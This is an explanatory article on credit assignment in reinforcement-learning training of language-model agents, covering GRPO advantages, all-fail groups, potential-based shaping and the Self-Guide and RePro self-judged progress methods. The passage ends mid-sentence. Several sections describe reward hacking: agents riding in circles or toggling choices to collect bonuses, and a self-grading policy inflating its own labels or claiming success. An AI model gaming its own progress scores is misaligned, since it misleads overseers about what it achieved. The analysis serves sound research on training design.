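# Self-Judged Progress, Critics and Process Reward Models in Training Long-Horizon AI Agents

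## Why does a single reward at the end of a long task teach an agent so little?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by issuing a command, reading the reply and issuing another, until it finishes the task or runs out of time. These agents repair software, search the web and operate desktop computers. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

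The model being trained is called the *policy* because it chooses the agent's next action. A *turn* is one response from the model and the environment's reply, and a *trajectory*, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt. In most agent training the only reward is an *outcome reward*, a single score at the end of the attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design* describes this as typical even in tasks with many turns. Outcome rewards measure what the developer wants, and a program can often compute them, but they don't show which turns helped. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*. The proposed solutions add a score for each turn, which may come from the agent's own judgement of its progress or from an outside source.

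### A blue shirt in five turns

An agent might be told to buy a blue shirt in size medium from a simulated online shop. It can succeed in five turns by searching, opening an item, choosing the colour, choosing the size and buying. The shop returns a reward of 1 for the right shirt and 0 for anything else. In one failed attempt, the agent picks black in the third turn and gets a reward of 0, even though it handled the other four turns correctly.

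The example simplifies WebShop, a benchmark in which an agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request. WebShop itself gives partial credit for near misses. Two other simulated worlds appear often in this research. ALFWorld is a text-based household where the agent does chores such as heating, cooling or cleaning an object and putting it in its place. ScienceWorld is a text-based laboratory where the agent does school-level science experiments.

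### From one reward to an update

A reward becomes a training signal through the *advantage*, which measures how much better an attempt did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the attempt's actions more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Much agent training takes its baseline from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy attempts the same task several times and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, write the advantage of attempt i as

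Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ the mean reward of the group, σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the shopping agent makes four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The success gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions for the standard deviation vary. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root gives 1.5 and −0.5. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, leaves out the standard deviation, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. Within a single group, these choices only rescale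 the numbers.

GRPO then assigns the attempt's advantage to every token the policy wrote, across all its turns, as *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the wrong-colour attempt, the choice of black rightly gets −0.58, but so do the good search, the right item and the correct size.

GRPO can still learn that the search was good by comparing attempts that began differently. If all four attempts opened with the same search, the pushes on it cancel, +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, because the four advantages sum to zero. (GRPO also averages over each attempt's length and limits the size of each change, which disturbs the cancellation a little.) But suppose two of the failures began with a poor search. The good search then appears in the success and in the wrong-colour attempt, for a net push of about +1.15, while the poor search gets −1.15. Over many groups,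 the effects of luck tend to average out, because a turn that raises the chance of success appears in successes more often than in failures. GRPO therefore needs many attempts containing the good search, alongside both good and bad turns, to distinguish its effect from the luck of what came after it.

### When every attempt fails

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all four succeed, but then the policy already does the task. Hou and colleagues worry about the all-fail group, which gives the policy no success to reinforce. The final outcomes can't be used to rank the failed attempts, even though, as *TRCA* (2026) adds, their intermediate steps may differ. *TRCA* proposes step-level scores as a remedy.

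Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward are common. Zhai and Wang had Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, attempt 100 ALFWorld tasks eight times each. All eight attempts failed on 25 tasks and succeeded on 14, and results were mixed on the other 61. During their training runs, the share of groups with identical rewards stayed around 40 per cent. These groups also shrink the update from the rest of the batch, because the training loss is averaged over all attempts. An attempt with zero advantage adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. If half the batch has zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without those attempts.

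More training does not reliably eliminate these groups. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studied agents that operate phone apps, found that groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to increase. As a policy becomes more deterministic, it gets a given task consistently right or consistently wrong. It is harder to establish how much harm these groups do. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that a higher share of all-fail problems predicts lower performance across training checkpoints, but weaker models fail whole groups more often, so the correlation would appear even if the groups did no harm.

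Hou and colleagues describe a software repair that gives better evidence that useful work goes to waste. The task was to fix a division-by-zero error that occurred when a program wrote an empty array to storage. One attempt reproduced the error, inspected the right helper function and changed a setting that fixed the reported example. It passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests written for the issue, but failed the other, so its reward was 0. Every other attempt in the group failed too, so GRPO gave this attempt's turns an advantage of zero. The researchers went back to the point after turn 20, before the agent had edited any production code, let a stronger model write a few turns, and returned control to the original policy. They tried three such insertions and ran three continuations from each. The policy completed the repair in all three continuations after one insertion, in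 one after another, and in none after the last, so the first 20 turns were a usable start.

The researchers used that single case to illustrate their method, but their aggregate result supports the same conclusion. Of the software tasks that the policy initially failed, it solved 18.9 per cent after training with these mid-course corrections, compared with 8.1 per cent after GRPO alone. However, some of the gain must come from the stronger model's knowledge, and the comparison does not separate that from the benefit of locating the fault.

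### The echo trap

A shrinking spread of rewards can also be an early sign of collapse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small models in four environments: Bandit, a one-turn choice with noisy payoffs; Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; Frozen Lake, a walk over a slippery grid; and WebShop. Scores on Bandit and Sokoban improved and then collapsed. Early in the Bandit runs, the policy reasoned in varied ways about what the symbols might mean, but later it repeated the same fixed phrases. The researchers called this the *echo trap*, in which training amplifies a template that happened to earn reward and the policy stops exploring alternatives.

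The spread of rewards often became unstable before the average reward fell. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, when performance was still close to its best, and the average collapsed at step 90. That run used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which takes its baseline from a learned predictor of reward instead of a group average. The predictor delayed collapse on Bandit and Sokoban but did not prevent it. Training only on tasks with a wide spread of rewards was more effective. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the 75 per cent of tasks with the widest spread extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping only the top half avoided the collapse.

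A follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), offers a mechanism. The usual training objective includes terms unrelated to success at the task, such as a penalty for drifting away from the original model and a bonus for varied output. When the researchers sorted tasks by the spread of their rewards, the part of the update that came from reward grew with the spread, while the part from the other terms stayed flat. In a group with almost no spread, the other terms therefore dominate, and they push the policy in the same direction whatever the task is. This means a group in which every attempt fails can still change the model's weights, even though it teaches nothing about the task. The policy can end up with reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the problem, a failure the researchers call template collapse.

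### What length does to the signal

This mechanism doesn't depend on task length, but length matters for other reasons, and agent tasks are long. The ranges below come from Zhang.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1 | 200–800 |
| MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| ALFWorld, WebShop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
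| WebArena (tasks on simulated websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (repairs to real software) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

An agent can use as many tokens on a hard competition problem as on a shopping task. But the shopping task is split into turns, and each turn brings in a reply that the policy did not write and cannot fully predict. On the software tasks of Hou and colleagues, one of the two models they trained averaged 83.7 turns per attempt.

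Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, sorted 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that outcome-only signals grow uninformative as the *horizon*, the number of sequential decisions a task requires, grows. They report this as a pattern in the literature and do not offer a measured curve. A toy calculation shows one reason to expect this. If a policy gets each turn right 95 per cent of the time and a single mistake ruins the attempt, it succeeds at a five-turn task 77 per cent of the time, and eight attempts almost never all fail. At 84 turns, it succeeds about 1.3 per cent of the time, and nine in ten groups of eight attempts contain no success. Real agents recover from many of their mistakes, so the calculation understates their success rates, but success does become rarer as tasks get longer.

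Task length alone does not determine how much noise a single final reward adds to the learning signal. Zhang writes early in the survey that when a pass-or-fail reward has to cover 100 turns, each action's signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times worse than when there is only one turn. Later in the survey, Zhang writes that the noise does not follow "a universal horizon-only multiplier" and that it depends on the baseline, the distribution of trajectories and how the contributions of different actions correlate. The later statement is correct, and the algebra shows why.

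The update from one attempt is the sum over all turns of (R − b)uₜ, where R is the final reward, b is the baseline and uₜ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make turn t's action more likely. Each turn's term contains the reward, the baseline and that turn's direction, but not the number of turns. If the shopping task had 95 extra turns of scrolling that never affected the purchase, the term for the colour choice would have the same average and variance as before. The claim about the ratio *per action* therefore fails even in this simple case.

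The padding adds noise to the update as a whole because 95 irrelevant terms now change the same weights. If the 100 terms are similar in size and uncorrelated, their sum has 100 times the variance of one term, so the noise, measured as standard deviation, is ten times larger. If only one turn matters, the signal stays constant and the signal-to-noise ratio gets ten times worse, or 100 times worse if the ratio is defined as squared signal over variance. If all 100 turns matter equally and their useful parts point the same way, the signal grows a hundredfold and the ratio of signal to standard deviation improves tenfold. If the noise terms are strongly correlated, as they may be when an agent repeats nearly the same action, the noise can grow as fast as the number of turns.

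A longer task makes the final reward less informative about a single turn when later turns can go wrong. If the right colour leads to a successful purchase nine times in ten and the wrong colour never does, the advantage of choosing the right colour is 0.9. Adding a stretch of later turns that the agent gets through only half the time cuts that advantage to 0.45. The size of the drop depends on how likely the agent is to fail in those turns, not just on how many there are.

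Zhang also cites the echo trap as a symptom of noisy credit over long trajectories. The experiments in RAGEN only weakly support that interpretation. Attempts lasted at most five turns, and training collapsed on the one-turn Bandit task but not on WebShop, the most realistic of the four tasks.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

An obvious remedy is to give the agent extra reward along the way, but this can teach it the wrong behaviour. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Similarly, a shopping agent that received a bonus for every click on "blue", and no penalty for undoing the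 click, could collect bonuses by switching the colour back and forth. Behaviour that raises the measured reward without doing the intended task any better is called *reward hacking*.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the trap, which researchers call *potential-based shaping*. Give every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential; an estimate of how close the task is to completion would do. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add to the ordinary reward

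F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The theorem holds that any policy which is best with the bonus is also best without it, and the other way round. The proof is short. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of those actions does not change. The cyclist who rides away from the goal now pays back what riding towards it earned.

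The guarantee requires the bonus to be exactly this difference of potentials. Agent training often leaves rewards undiscounted (γ = 1), and Klassen adds that in this case every attempt must eventually reach an end state that has zero potential and yields no further reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may make an inferior policy look best, unless one knows more about the task. According to the online notes *Reward Shaping*, this second result relies on an assumption about which transitions between states are possible. The notes also credit Devlin and Kudenko with a 2012 extension of the theorem to potentials that change over time, which matters when the potential comes from a model still in training.

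With γ = 1 the bonuses over n turns are

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)).

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general form, γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and works out what it implies for tasks that end.

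In the shop, the potential is an estimate of the chance of success. It starts at 0.3, and under the rules it becomes zero once the attempt ends.

| Turn | Wrong colour: potential after the turn | Bonus | Right colour: potential after the turn | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Open item | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Choose colour | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Choose size | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
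| Buy | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Sum | | −0.3 | | −0.3 |

The large negative bonus in the failed attempt falls on the turn with the mistake. The correct purchase has a bonus of −0.9, but the outcome reward of 1 arrives in the same turn, so that turn's total is +0.1. The bonuses add up to −0.3 in both attempts, so they cannot change which attempt is better.

A developer gains nothing by adding up the bonuses and giving GRPO one total per attempt. Every total shifts by the same −0.3, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean, so rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 still produce advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. The turn-by-turn detail survives only if the algorithm credits turns separately. Even then, the theorem is about policies that maximise the sum of all rewards, so it doesn't cover an algorithm that credits each turn only with its own bonus and ignores later rewards.

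Setting the potential to zero at the end is just as important. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the potentials are left in place and there is no discounting, the agent prefers the first state, because its reward and potential add up to 1,000 rather than 110. The state in which a turn limit cuts off an attempt also counts as an end state. If the potential is the agent's own estimate of its progress and isn't reset to zero at the end, the agent can increase its total reward by claiming success. In the wrong-colour attempt, a final estimate of 1 changes the total bonus from −0.3 to +0.7.

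The theorem guarantees only that the goal stays the same. How fast the agent learns depends on the choice of potential. Klassen notes that a good potential approximates the best expected future reward from each state.

### Who supplies the score

Several kinds of scorer can produce such estimates or score turns in some other way. A *critic* is a learned value function that predicts the expected final reward from the current point in a trajectory. In PPO, it supplies the baseline. A *process reward model*, or PRM, is a model trained or prompted to score the individual steps of an attempt. A language model prompted to grade an attempt or a step is also called an *LLM judge*. A *verifier* is a check against the environment or a known answer, such as a test suite or a query to the shop's order database. A *self-judged progress signal* is a step score that the policy itself produces. The policy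 may state the score in words ("about 60 per cent done"), as in the methods Self-Guide and RePro, or a program may compute it from the probabilities the policy assigns to pieces of text.

These labels overlap. AgentPRM, for instance, is called a process reward model, but in Zhang's account it learns to predict future reward by the standard method for training critics. Knowing whose weights produce the score, what the scorer sees, and what it was trained to match is more informative than the label.

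| Signal | Whose weights | What the scorer sees | What its training matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Usually a separate network | The trajectory so far, sometimes with extra information | Final rewards of earlier attempts |
| PRM | A separate model | The step and what preceded it, sometimes the whole trajectory | Step labels or estimated chances of success; nothing specific if only prompted |
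| Verifier | None; it is ordinary code | The environment's state or a reference answer | Nothing; a person writes the rule |
| Self-judged signal | The policy's current weights | Usually the agent's own transcript | Usually no separate target |

Training a policy can change its scorer only if the two share weights. When the policy grades itself, an update that makes it better at shopping may also make it a more generous grader, and higher grades increase its reward. Training the policy doesn't change a test suite or a separate model with fixed weights, although the policy may still learn to produce work that such a scorer overrates.

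Scorers differ in the information they use. A scorer's *grounding* is its evidence, which may be only the transcript or may also include what it finds by inspecting the environment. In the shop, the transcript shows that the agent clicked "blue", but only the order record shows whether the click registered. GiGPO uses the environment in another way, by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same state. A scorer may judge each turn as it happens, or in *hindsight*, after seeing the whole trajectory and its outcome. It may also have *privileged information*, facts that the acting agent never gets, such as the reference answer.

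Zhang constructs an extreme case to show how far missing evidence can mislead. A hidden coin decides which of two actions the agent takes, the visible history is always the same, and the observed reward is always 1. These records are fully consistent both with a world where the first action is better than the second by half a point on average and with a world where it is worse by half a point. A scorer that reads only the records cannot tell which world produced them. The construction needs an action that depends on something the records omit, so it is a serious concern where the logs leave out part of what the policy saw, but applies less to an agent whose logs contain everything the policy read.

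Real outcomes correct a scorer only if it is trained to match them. If a critic predicts 0.9 for shopping tasks that keep failing, its next update lowers the prediction. A model that only follows a grading prompt gets no such correction, even if its comments sound sensible.

A frozen copy of the policy, which grades attempts while the original keeps learning, is one borderline case between a self-judge and an outside judge. CAPO comes close to this arrangement. In Zhang's description, the same language model, or a prompted version of it, criticises each reasoning step, and Zhang warns that it may systematically overrate its own work. A frozen copy belongs with the outside judges because training can't change how generously it grades. But it starts with all the policy's blind spots, so its agreement with the policy is weak evidence that either is right. It may also have more information than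 the policy, as in CriticSearch, a method for search agents that gives a frozen judge the complete trajectory and the correct answer.

The other is a critic that shares the policy's network, with a small extra output that predicts the final reward. Most of the weights that produce the score belong to the policy, but this is still a critic because it is trained to match its predictions to actual outcomes. Because they share weights, each update to the policy shifts the critic's predictions, and errors in the critic's training can disturb the policy.

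## How can an agent's stated judgement of its own progress become a reward?

A developer who wants a score for every turn can prompt the policy to assess its progress and convert the answer to a number. This requires no second model and no human labels. The developer must decide when to prompt for the assessment and how to use the answer in the training update. The timing matters because an agent halfway through a task has less information than one that has seen the result. Self-Guide (2026) and RePro (2026) differ on both decisions.

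### A label before every action

*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Guide. Before each action, the policy reads the task and the trajectory so far and writes two lines, a short reason and a label. The label is positive if the latest step clearly moved the task forward or gathered information for it, negative if the step wasted effort or did harm, and neutral otherwise. The policy then chooses its action with both lines in its context.

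A program converts the labels to +0.1, 0 and −0.1, adds them up and combines the sum with the outcome reward:

R = R_env + λ(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here R_env is the outcome reward, gₜ is the number for the label at turn t, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The total R replaces the outcome reward in GRPO's advantage formula.

The weight λ follows a fixed schedule. In runs of 100 training steps, it stays at zero until step 40, rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and returns to zero by step 80. The late start gives the policy time to learn to write useful assessments before they count as reward. The weight returns to zero because the labels are not a difference of potentials, so the shaping theorem does not guarantee that they leave the goal unchanged.

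The table shows how the labels work in four attempts by the shopping agent, using invented but plausible labels and λ at 1. One attempt buys the right shirt, one picks black after a good search, and two begin with a poor search and fail. The first label in each attempt is neutral because nothing has happened yet, and the purchase gets no label because the attempt ends there.

| Attempt | Labels before the five actions | Label sum | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage without labels |
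|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right shirt | 0, +, +, +, + | 0.4 | 1.4 | +1.72 | +1.73 |
| Black, after a good search | 0, +, +, −, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.36 | −0.58 |
| Poor search (two attempts) | 0, −, 0, 0, 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.68 each | −0.58 each |

The labels distinguish between the failed attempts, which the outcome alone could not do. But GRPO still gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage. The agent correctly labelled the click on black as a mistake, yet training discouraged that click less than before. Its advantage rose from −0.58 to −0.36 because the positive labels for the search and the item raised the attempt's total. If the agent had swapped its labels for the search and the click on black, the sum and the update would have been identical. The paper describes the labels as step-level reward, but its equations use only their sum, so the labels rank whole attempts without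 crediting single turns.

The labels have the most influence when attempts have the same outcome. Suppose all four attempts fail and their labels sum to 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the first attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. GRPO computes the same advantages for one real purchase and three failures. Without the labels, the policy would learn nothing about the task from this group, but a couple of labels are enough to produce a full-sized update.

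The schedule doesn't soften this effect. In a group with tied outcomes, λ multiplies both the differences between the attempts and the standard deviation that divides them, so it cancels. The labels therefore act at full strength in such groups from almost as soon as λ rises above zero until it returns to zero. The gradual increase limits the labels' influence only in groups with mixed outcomes.

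Because the policy writes the labels, GRPO also applies the advantage to them. For the first 40 steps, this reinforces assessments that precede successful actions. After that, a positive label raises the total directly, even if it is false, which gives the policy an incentive to inflate its labels.

### How much the reward adds to the advice

In Self-Guide, the agent writes an assessment before acting and also earns reward for it. To separate the effects of these two changes, Wang and colleagues trained some agents that wrote and read the assessments but earned no reward for them. Each cell below gives the success rate in per cent for plain GRPO, GRPO with the assessments, and the full method, in that order.

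| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.7, 81.3, 89.8 | 42.6, 49.3, 52.1 | 32.0, 49.2, 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7, 91.4, 96.9 | 59.3, 62.6, 65.0 | 71.9, 77.3, 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6, 92.2, 95.3 | 64.0, 72.5, 75.4 | 65.6, 76.6, 80.5 |

Both steps helped in all nine combinations. On average, the assessments added 8.2 points and the reward another 4.1, so about two thirds of the gain came from advice the agent gave itself while acting. Part of that benefit may come simply from writing more before acting. Without the assessments, the agent can skip its reasoning in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and the experiments include no control in which it writes just as much without judging its progress.

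The effect of the reward depends heavily on its timing, as the smallest model showed on WebShop.

| Training method | Success on WebShop (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.0 |
| Assessments, label reward from the start | 39.7 |
| Assessments, no label reward | 49.2 |
| Assessments, label reward without the final reduction | 53.2 |
| Assessments, full schedule | 56.3 |

Rewarding the labels from the start scored 9.5 points lower than not rewarding them. Starting at step 15 or 25 also did worse than starting at step 40. These results support the view that an untrained policy's judgements are too poor to optimise against. The evidence for the final reduction is weaker, because the gap is 3.1 points and the results don't include the spread across repeated runs. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 2.9 to 6.7 points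 on the same benchmark between runs that differed only in their random seed.

The gain from Self-Guide also shrank under a stronger training algorithm. With DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, the same small model reached 72.2 per cent on WebShop without Self-Guide and 78.1 per cent with it, a gain of 5.9 points compared with 24.3 under GRPO. DAPO alone also did much better than GRPO with the full Self-Guide method, so part of the larger gain probably came from compensating for a weakness in that GRPO run.

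Without any training, the assessments raised Qwen3-4B from 20.3 to 58.6 per cent on ALFWorld but only from 11.3 to 17.6 per cent on WebShop. On WebShop, the agent's criticism of its own work made it less likely to buy too early but didn't show it what to do instead. Among failed attempts, the share in which it bought something without selecting any required attribute fell from 69.1 to 21.6 per cent, while the share in which it kept repeating the same search rose from 17.5 to 67.8 per cent.

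### A stronger teacher's labels did not transfer

If early judgements are poor, a developer might train the judge first. Wang and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B as teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as student. The student labelled each step using only the trajectory up to that point. The teacher saw the whole trajectory and its outcome, and scored the student's labels from −1 to 1. The labels improved by the teacher's standard, but they made agent training unstable when used as reward and brought no lasting gain when used only as advice.

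The researchers blame a mismatch between the fixed trajectories the student learned to judge from and the agent's changing behaviour during training. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. The teacher's scores may have been wrong, or may have depended on later events that the student couldn't foresee.

A second experiment supports the idea that judgement improves along with the policy. The researchers froze a WebShop policy at training step 40 and gave it assessments from checkpoints at steps 10, 40 and 80. The frozen policy's success rate was 18.0, 25.0 and 27.0 per cent respectively. The later checkpoints wrote more useful advice, but they may not have scored more accurately, because a checkpoint that shops better can hint at the right action while getting the label wrong.

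### Judging again after the outcome

In RePro, short for Retrospective Progress-Aware Training, the agent judges each step twice, the second time after it knows how the attempt ended. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, motivated this with a pilot study on 256 WebShop tasks. They used two large models that they did not train, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.1.

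In one condition, the model estimated its progress as a percentage before each action. In another, it first read two successful trajectories that the same model had annotated in hindsight with progress estimates. A control used the same trajectories with random percentages and made-up reasons instead of the annotations.

| Condition | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (% success) | GPT-5.1 (% success) |
|---|---|---|
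| No progress estimate | 57.4 | 42.8 |
| Direct estimate | 53.5 | 36.3 |
| Estimate after hindsight demonstrations | 59.6 | 47.3 |
| Estimate after demonstrations with random annotations | 57.8 | 45.3 |

The researchers give an example that could come from the blue-shirt task. After the same actions and observations, the direct estimate of progress was 80 per cent because it wrongly counted a colour as already selected. The estimate with demonstrations was 45 per cent because it counted the colour as only available.

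The harm from direct estimates is clearer than the benefit from hindsight. The real annotations beat the random ones by only about two points on each model, or roughly five of the 256 tasks, and a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about three points with that number of tasks. The direct estimator saw the accumulated history, including its own earlier estimates, whereas the estimator given demonstrations saw only those, the instruction and the current page. Some of the harm may therefore have come from the model relying on its earlier mistaken estimates.

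### From hindsight estimates to step rewards

Before each action, a RePro agent writes an estimate eₜ of how much of the task is complete. After the attempt, the same model reads a summary of its actions, its estimates and the outcome, and writes a new estimate pₜ for every step. Both estimates range from 0 to 1. RePro adds five terms to the environment's reward.

| Term | Formula | Range over an attempt |
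|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.1(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) at each turn, 0 at the last | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Agreement | (0.2/T)(1 − \|pₜ − eₜ\|) at each of the T turns | 0 to 0.2 |
| Correlation | 0.3 × the correlation between the two series | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Format | 0.1 for a readable list of hindsight estimates, −0.1 otherwise | −0.1 or 0.1 |
| Boundary | −0.2 × the distance of the first eₜ from 0 and, after a success, of the last from 1 | −0.4 to 0 |

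These numbers are small compared with the outcome reward. RePro trains with Feng and colleagues' algorithm, GiGPO, whose WebShop set-up gives 10 for a success and 0 for a failure. Ma and colleagues appear to use the same scale, since they count an attempt as successful if its final reward is at least 9. The progress term is therefore at most 1 per cent of the reward for success. Most of the self-generated reward comes from making the estimates written during the attempt match those written afterwards.

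Unlike GRPO, GiGPO can credit single turns. It sums two advantages. The first compares the total rewards of whole attempts. The second compares the rewards that followed each action taken on the same page in different attempts, discounting later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per turn. RePro doesn't divide either comparison by a standard deviation, so small differences stay small.

For the shopping agent, the hindsight estimates might look like this.

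| Turn | Wrong colour: estimate before the turn | Progress reward | Right colour: estimate before the turn | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Open item | 0.2 | +0.02 | 0.2 | +0.02 |
| Choose colour | 0.4 | −0.03 | 0.4 | +0.03 |
| Choose size | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.03 |
| Buy | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sum | | +0.01 | | +0.10 |

The click on black correctly receives the negative reward. Both attempts chose a colour on the same page, so GiGPO compares the two clicks. The progress rewards from that turn onwards come to −0.03 for black and 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0585 for blue, a gap of 0.0885. The discounted reward for the purchase adds 9.025 to the gap, so the progress term hardly matters when one attempt succeeds.

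It could matter when both attempts fail. Suppose a second failed attempt chooses blue but then the wrong size, and its hindsight estimates are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. Its progress rewards from the colour click onwards come to 0.03 − 0.95 × 0.05 = −0.0175, against −0.03 for black. GiGPO now scores blue higher, but only by 0.0125, because the later mistake cancels most of the credit for choosing the right colour.

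The other terms can easily obscure such a gap. If the correlation between the two series of estimates is 0.9 in one attempt and 0.5 in the other, the correlation term creates a discounted gap of about 0.11 at the colour click, which is nearly nine times as large but doesn't indicate which colour was right.

### What RePro's experiments show

Ma and colleagues compared RePro with a baseline that uses the same algorithm and states its progress while acting, but earns no reward for doing so. The figures are success rates averaged over ten late checkpoints. The last column shows a variant that used the raw progress estimates made during the attempt as step rewards.

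| Task and model | Baseline | RePro | Raw estimates as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.2 | 76.1 | 70.5 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.2 | 79.7 | 70.9 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7 | 80.5 | 70.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.5 | 96.0 | 65.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4 | 97.5 | 96.6 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 74.1 | 81.6 | 80.1 |

RePro beat the baseline in every comparison. Over three runs of the smallest model on WebShop, RePro averaged 76.2 per cent (standard deviation 1.2) and the baseline averaged 65.8 per cent (standard deviation 8.7), so RePro's results also varied less between runs.

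Rewarding the raw estimates helped in four cases and hurt in two, with the largest loss for the smallest model on ALFWorld. One possible reason for the losses is that this variant rewards the level of the estimate at every turn. An agent that reports 80 per cent for ten turns collects the reward ten times, whereas a reward for changes in the estimate gives it nothing after the first rise. ALFWorld allows 50 turns, so an agent can collect the reward many times. But the larger model gained 5.2 points on the same benchmark, so the form of the reward can't be the whole explanation.

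RePro also relies on outside help before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers collected successful trajectories from agents they had already trained with GiGPO. An external model, DeepSeek-V4, added hindsight estimates, and the agent learned to imitate the annotated trajectories. Without this warmup, training was unstable for the two smaller models. The 7B model could train without it but scored 4.3 points lower. The agent's current weights produce its judgements, but it first learned how to grade from DeepSeek-V4's estimates. The warmup contained only successful trajectories, so the agent had to learn to grade failures without examples.

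The best checkpoints on WebShop show how much each stage contributed.

| Model | Baseline | With warmup, no hindsight reward | Full RePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.4 | 75.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.9 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 79.7 | 84.4 |

The hindsight stage added between 4.7 and 6.6 points beyond the warmup, but the experiments don't show which of its reward terms caused the gain. Given the sizes of the terms, those for agreement and correlation are at least as likely to have caused it as the progress differences. The agreement and correlation terms train the agent to write, while acting, the estimate it would give later, and a more realistic estimate may help it choose the next action. If so, RePro, like Self-Guide, works largely by giving the agent better advice.

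### Does the hindsight reward leave the goal unchanged?

RePro's progress term looks like potential-based shaping, with the hindsight estimate as the potential. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, give a general condition for testing it. They studied rewards that an agent generates for itself, such as a bonus for curiosity, and allowed the potential to depend on anything, including the agent's history. A bonus of the form γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ changes the return from turn t onwards by

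γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

where N is the time at which the attempt ends. The best policies stay the same if the expected value of this expression doesn't depend on the action at turn t. RePro departs from the condition in three ways.

The first departure concerns discounting. RePro's reward is a plain difference, without the factor γ on the later estimate. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, whose robots learn from a similar reward, show how to split such a difference. Applied to RePro, the split is

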